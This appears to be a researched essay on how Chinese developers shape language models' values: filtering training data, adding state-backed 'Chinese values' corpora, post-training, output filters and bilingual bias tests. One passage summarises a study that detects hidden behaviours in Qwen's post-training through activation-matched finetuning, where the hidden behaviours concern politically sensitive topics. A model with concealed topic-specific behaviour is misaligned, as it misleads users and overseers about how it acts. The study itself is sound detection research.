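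The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Alibaba's claim is about the quantity of Chinese text and the warnings are mostly about good text that any developer can access. Tencent owns WeChat and ByteDance owns Douyin, so each may also have text from its closed platform that DeepSeek cannot get. But owning a platform doesn't guarantee that a company will use its text. Su and colleagues worked at WeChat, and they list web pages, books, news, forums and academic writing as the sources for WeLM but do not mention WeChat posts.

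Yu and colleagues found some support for the view that quality matters more than quantity. They trained one small model on Chinese text that their filter had rated as educational, and another on the same amount of unfiltered text. The first did much better on Chinese exam questions. A third model, trained on machine-written Chinese textbooks and stories, did only slightly better than the second, which the researchers blamed on the repetitive style of its training text. Developers may therefore be unable to fill the gap with machine-written text alone.

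The shortage probably matters less for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where English text covers the same ground, than for knowledge recorded mainly in Chinese, such as court rulings. Fu and colleagues report that China's courts published more than 23 million judgments online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, as of December. English text can't supply the content of the missing judgments. Fu and colleagues make their own exception for text that expresses Chinese values, which they consider both scarce and impossible to replace by translation.

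## How developers handle values without giving up foreign-language data

Chinese developers can influence a model's values while keeping foreign-language text in its corpus. They can remove particular documents, add text that expresses the values they want, shape the model's answers in post-training, and check those answers before users see them. Alibaba has written about all four methods, but in much more detail about some than others.

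### Filtering individual documents

For the first Qwen models, Bai and colleagues scored web pages with several models, including some for identifying "potentially offensive or inappropriate content", and reviewed samples by hand. They don't define either term, so the filter could have removed only pornography and slurs, or it could also have removed a foreign editorial about Tibet.

Alibaba also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for Qwen3 by safety, among other properties. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the labels help with filtering and mixing data, so Alibaba may have deleted unsafe documents or just used fewer of them. The report doesn't give the criteria for safety or the amount of text removed.

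Two smaller laboratories were more specific. 01.AI's report on Yi mentions a classifier that removed violence, pornography and political propaganda, but not what it treated as propaganda. Baichuan filtered violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech out of the data for Baichuan 2, and gave extra weight to several million web pages from reputable sites on subjects such as law, policy and traditional virtues. Those pages were in Chinese and English, so Baichuan apparently did not regard English as a sign of bad values.

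Regulators have also pushed developers to drop data sources. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the Cyberspace Administration's account of an enforcement campaign between April and July 2025, during which Baichuan "stopped using questionable data sources" and set strict standards for its web crawlers. The account doesn't name the sources, so it's unclear whether any were foreign.

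### Adding text that expresses Chinese values

In Alibaba's white paper, Fu and colleagues accept the main premise behind concerns that foreign data imports values. They describe a language model as a probability distribution and write that the mix of sources in its training data gives it attitudes like those of the people who wrote them. They propose adding more text that expresses Chinese values rather than using less English.

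They argue that translation can't supply such text because even a good translation keeps the biases of the source language. For example, an American advice column translated into Chinese still gives American advice. The text they want includes classical Chinese works, e-books on traditional culture, and mainstream media articles that reflect local values. Much of it is hard to obtain, and they report that China has digitised less than 30% of its ancient books.

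Fu and colleagues also blame censorship, in mild terms, writing that there is little high-quality public text with Chinese values online because the authorities rely heavily on deletion. If they are right, rules meant to protect official values have made it harder to train a model on Chinese values.

Some experiments support the idea that selected text changes a model's answers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found media coordinated by the Chinese state in open training corpora, and showed through pre-training experiments that such text can make a model more favourable towards the leaders and institutions it promotes. This doesn't establish that more Confucian classics would change a model's advice about ageing parents. The study also suggests that developers who collect Chinese web pages will get some official opinion even if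 they don't look for it.

The white paper does not estimate how much Chinese-values text a model needs, but it discloses that Qwen's Chinese text came mainly from public websites such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Baidu's encyclopedia. Very little came from government data. In 2024, then, most of Qwen's Chinese text was probably ordinary writing by internet users rather than classics or official media.

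### Industrial and ideological datasets

The Chinese government is sponsoring new training datasets, but many of them have little to do with values. The National Data Administration's planned industrial datasets, for example, might make a model more useful to a power company without changing how the model answers political questions.

*主流价值语料生态联盟召开工作会* (2026), from People's Daily Online, reports on a June 2026 meeting of an alliance to develop a "mainstream values corpus". The article calls training text the "fuel" of large models and argues that the text's safety, quality and quantity directly affect how AI develops.

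The Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 is harder to classify, because its announcement gives the aim as providing "trusted data" for training models and does not mention values. The Cyber Security Association of China released the 120-gigabyte dataset on 15 September 2026 under the guidance of the national internet regulator, according to IT之家's *中文互联网基础语料4.0发布，120GB数据量助力大模型训练和AI发展* (2026). Its partners included Baidu, the speech technology company iFlytek and Zhihu.

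Cowhig presents the corpus as a way to keep training data "ideologically pure", but says only that its makers may have filtered out suspect material. Some political filtering seems likely because the regulator was involved. Filtering alone doesn't make it a Chinese-values corpus, since a dataset can omit banned opinions without promoting approved ones.

The corpus is also small, at 120 gigabytes. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so that much plain Chinese text would hold about 40 billion characters. Even at one token per character, that is about 0.1% of Qwen3's training corpus. A developer could repeat it or save it for the end of training, but alone it can do little to offset trillions of tokens of English.

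### Values in post-training

Fu and colleagues treat values mainly as a matter for post-training. They say the purpose of reinforcement learning from human feedback is to align the model's values with those of humans. They write of "human" values here, and of "Chinese" values only when discussing the pre-training corpus.

Alibaba's technical reports describe narrower training goals. Bai and colleagues trained the first Qwen on example answers that covered safety, among other subjects. Qwen3's last stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. One goal was "preference alignment", which *Qwen3 Technical Report* defines as making answers more helpful, more engaging and better in style. The report doesn't list moral or political values among the goals for that stage. Alibaba must have dealt with political content somewhere to offer Qwen to the public in China, but the report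 doesn't explain where.

Experiments with Qwen3's base models suggest that the example answers may matter more than the human feedback. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 base models on public English datasets. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive of, opposed to or neutral on the topic.

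Training on example answers changed the models' positions quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca, a machine-written set of tasks, barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15. The general pattern also held for the Qwen models.

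The researchers then trained models on people's preferences between answers, using three different methods. They describe the changes as minimal, which seems to understate them slightly, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the weaker effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions.

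Fu and colleagues' account could therefore be right for a developer whose annotators compare answers that differ in values. If the annotators mostly choose the clearer or friendlier answer, the effect on values may be small. Post-training can also introduce values from another model. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat made the models more neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an American model that tended to avoid taking sides. A Chinese developer that trained its model on such answers would give it the same habit.

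*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) offers indirect evidence about how Alibaba post-trained its Qwen models. The researchers trained a Qwen base model to reproduce the internal activity of its post-trained version on harmless prompts. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The same procedure showed no such gap in Meta's Llama 2. Qwen's post-training probably treated these topics differently, though the researchers do not conclude that Alibaba intended this.

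Developers seem to have made different choices about how their models handle political topics. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts, whereas DeepSeek's R1 showed a strong pattern of censorship. But a model that rarely refuses may still give one-sided answers.

Models' refusals are also weak evidence of how they handle family duty or other everyday values. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. Requests to organise people met more refusals than requests to express opinions, even when the event being organised was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles the priorities of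 Chinese internet censorship, but Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the pattern comes from the training data or from post-training.

### Alibaba's case for controlling output

Fu and colleagues want regulators to replace advance restrictions on training data with controls on model outputs and remedies when something goes wrong. They praise the 2023 Measures for moving in this direction. An earlier draft barred training data that infringed intellectual property rights, while the final version requires developers to respect those rights during training.

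They object specifically to the input rules on privacy and copyright, which would require them to get consent for all personal information and to find and delete text that might infringe copyright. They don't complain about limits on foreign-language text. Alibaba would therefore have a commercial reason to make this proposal even if values were not an issue.

Some developers already control output separately from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 in February and March 2025 by asking for comments on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese through DeepSeek's API. The API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. A check like this lets a developer block a banned answer without retraining the model or removing anything from its training data.

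Such checks have two weaknesses. As Liu and colleagues point out, a filter on a company's own service does not restrict copies of the model that run elsewhere. Alibaba releases many Qwen models for anyone to download, and those copies keep only what Alibaba trained into them. A filter that checks one answer at a time will also miss a gradual tilt in the model's advice.

The authorities show little sign of giving up control over training data. Zhuang Rongwen (2026), who heads the Cyberspace Administration, writes in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* that internet governance now extends beyond information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. The article appeared in the Communist Party's theory journal in December. The 2025 national standard also requires developers to filter their training data for banned content, though Alibaba's institute had argued for looser rules a year earlier.

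### Labelling harmful text instead of deleting it

In the white paper, Fu and colleagues similarly suggest that developers label samples of harmful text ("bad information") as unsafe rather than delete them all, because the labels help a model to recognise risks. This is plausible, since a model trained without any examples of insults may be unable to identify them in its own output.

Harvard researchers Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest test in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data. The researchers trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

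The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, but they also got better at detecting toxicity. On one set of prompts, the toxicity score of their continuations rose from 41.4 out of 100 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%.

Preference training reversed the order, lowering the score to 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text but only to 38.9 for the model trained without any. The benefit had begun to shrink at 20%. It was also much smaller when the models were trained on example answers instead, with scores of 39.3 without 4chan text and 37.6 with 10%. Keeping some harmful text can therefore make later correction more effective, but how much depends on the method of correction.

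That result concerns unlabelled text. The researchers also tested two methods of labelling each piece of training text for toxicity and then asking the finished model for non-toxic writing. On the same prompts, these methods scored 22.0 and 19.0, about half the ordinary filtered model's score. On a second set of prompts, they scored 28.3 and 30.1, hardly better than the ordinary model's 31.2. Labelling also made the model slightly worse at predicting normal text. These results partly support Alibaba's proposal, at least for very small models.

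The experiment is much weaker evidence about cultural values. People broadly agree that a chatbot should not produce racial abuse, and software can score a single sentence for it fairly well. They disagree about whether duty to parents should outweigh a career, so a developer would have to decide which answer to label foreign or undesirable.

The aim also differs, since the researchers wanted as little toxicity as possible, while a good adviser needs to understand both duty and independence and know when each matters. Abusive posts worked best as a small part of the corpus, whereas English may make up most of a Chinese model's training text. The researchers leave to future work the question of whether their results hold for anything besides toxicity.

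### How Chinese models answer in Chinese and English

If English text had given Chinese models the political attitudes of English-language writers, those attitudes should appear in the models' Chinese responses. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) compared how models responded in the two languages. They combined 60 political issues from American and Chinese news with everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model, checked against human judgements, rated how favourable each response was to the issue.

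The table gives the results for issues concerning China. The negative columns combine the researchers' categories "mostly con" and "only con".

| Model | Only positive, in English | Only positive, in Chinese | Negative, in English | Negative, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9% | 30.2% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3 | 6.3% | 29.5% | 27.1% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 22.1% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
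| Llama-3.3 | 7.0% | 16.7% | 39.7% | 32.6% |

DeepSeek-V3 was about as critical of China as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in English, but much more favourable in Chinese. The American models were also more favourable in Chinese, although their developers had no duty to uphold China's official values. Imitation of Chinese text in pre-training can explain this. Training on English text evidently did not override the opinions common in Chinese text, at least on these issues.

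The Chinese models changed more than the American ones, possibly because of extra Chinese text, post-training or both. Across all 60 issues, the prompt's language made slightly more difference than the developer's country.

Pan and Xu found the opposite when they measured refusals. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger.

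These findings are compatible, because the opinions in a model's writing may come largely from the training text, while refusals come more from what the developer does afterwards. Pan and Xu note that the ChatGLM version they tested predated the 2023 Measures, which fits this explanation, although one early model is weak evidence. Most of the models they tested date from 2023, and they caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

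On very sensitive subjects, the language of the question may make little difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a ten-question test on Taiwan's sovereignty in which refusing to answer and repeating Beijing's position both counted as failures. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English, while M2, from the Chinese company MiniMax, scored 5 in Chinese and 6 in English. Ten questions are too few for fine comparisons, but the zeros suggest that developers can enforce an official position in English as well as in Chinese.

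All these tests concern politics. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary moral judgement. The researchers had DeepSeek and four Western models rate how acceptable conduct was in various situations, some involving institutions and corruption. DeepSeek differed most from the Western models on the institutional situations in Mandarin, which the researchers regard as a sign of political moderation. This part of the study was exploratory.

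They also concluded that post-training pulls the Mandarin answers of all the models, including DeepSeek's, towards a Western moral baseline. If so, a Chinese model can follow the official line on politics and still reflect foreign moral judgements on other subjects. Some of those judgements may even have come from post-training, which Alibaba relies on to align a model's values.
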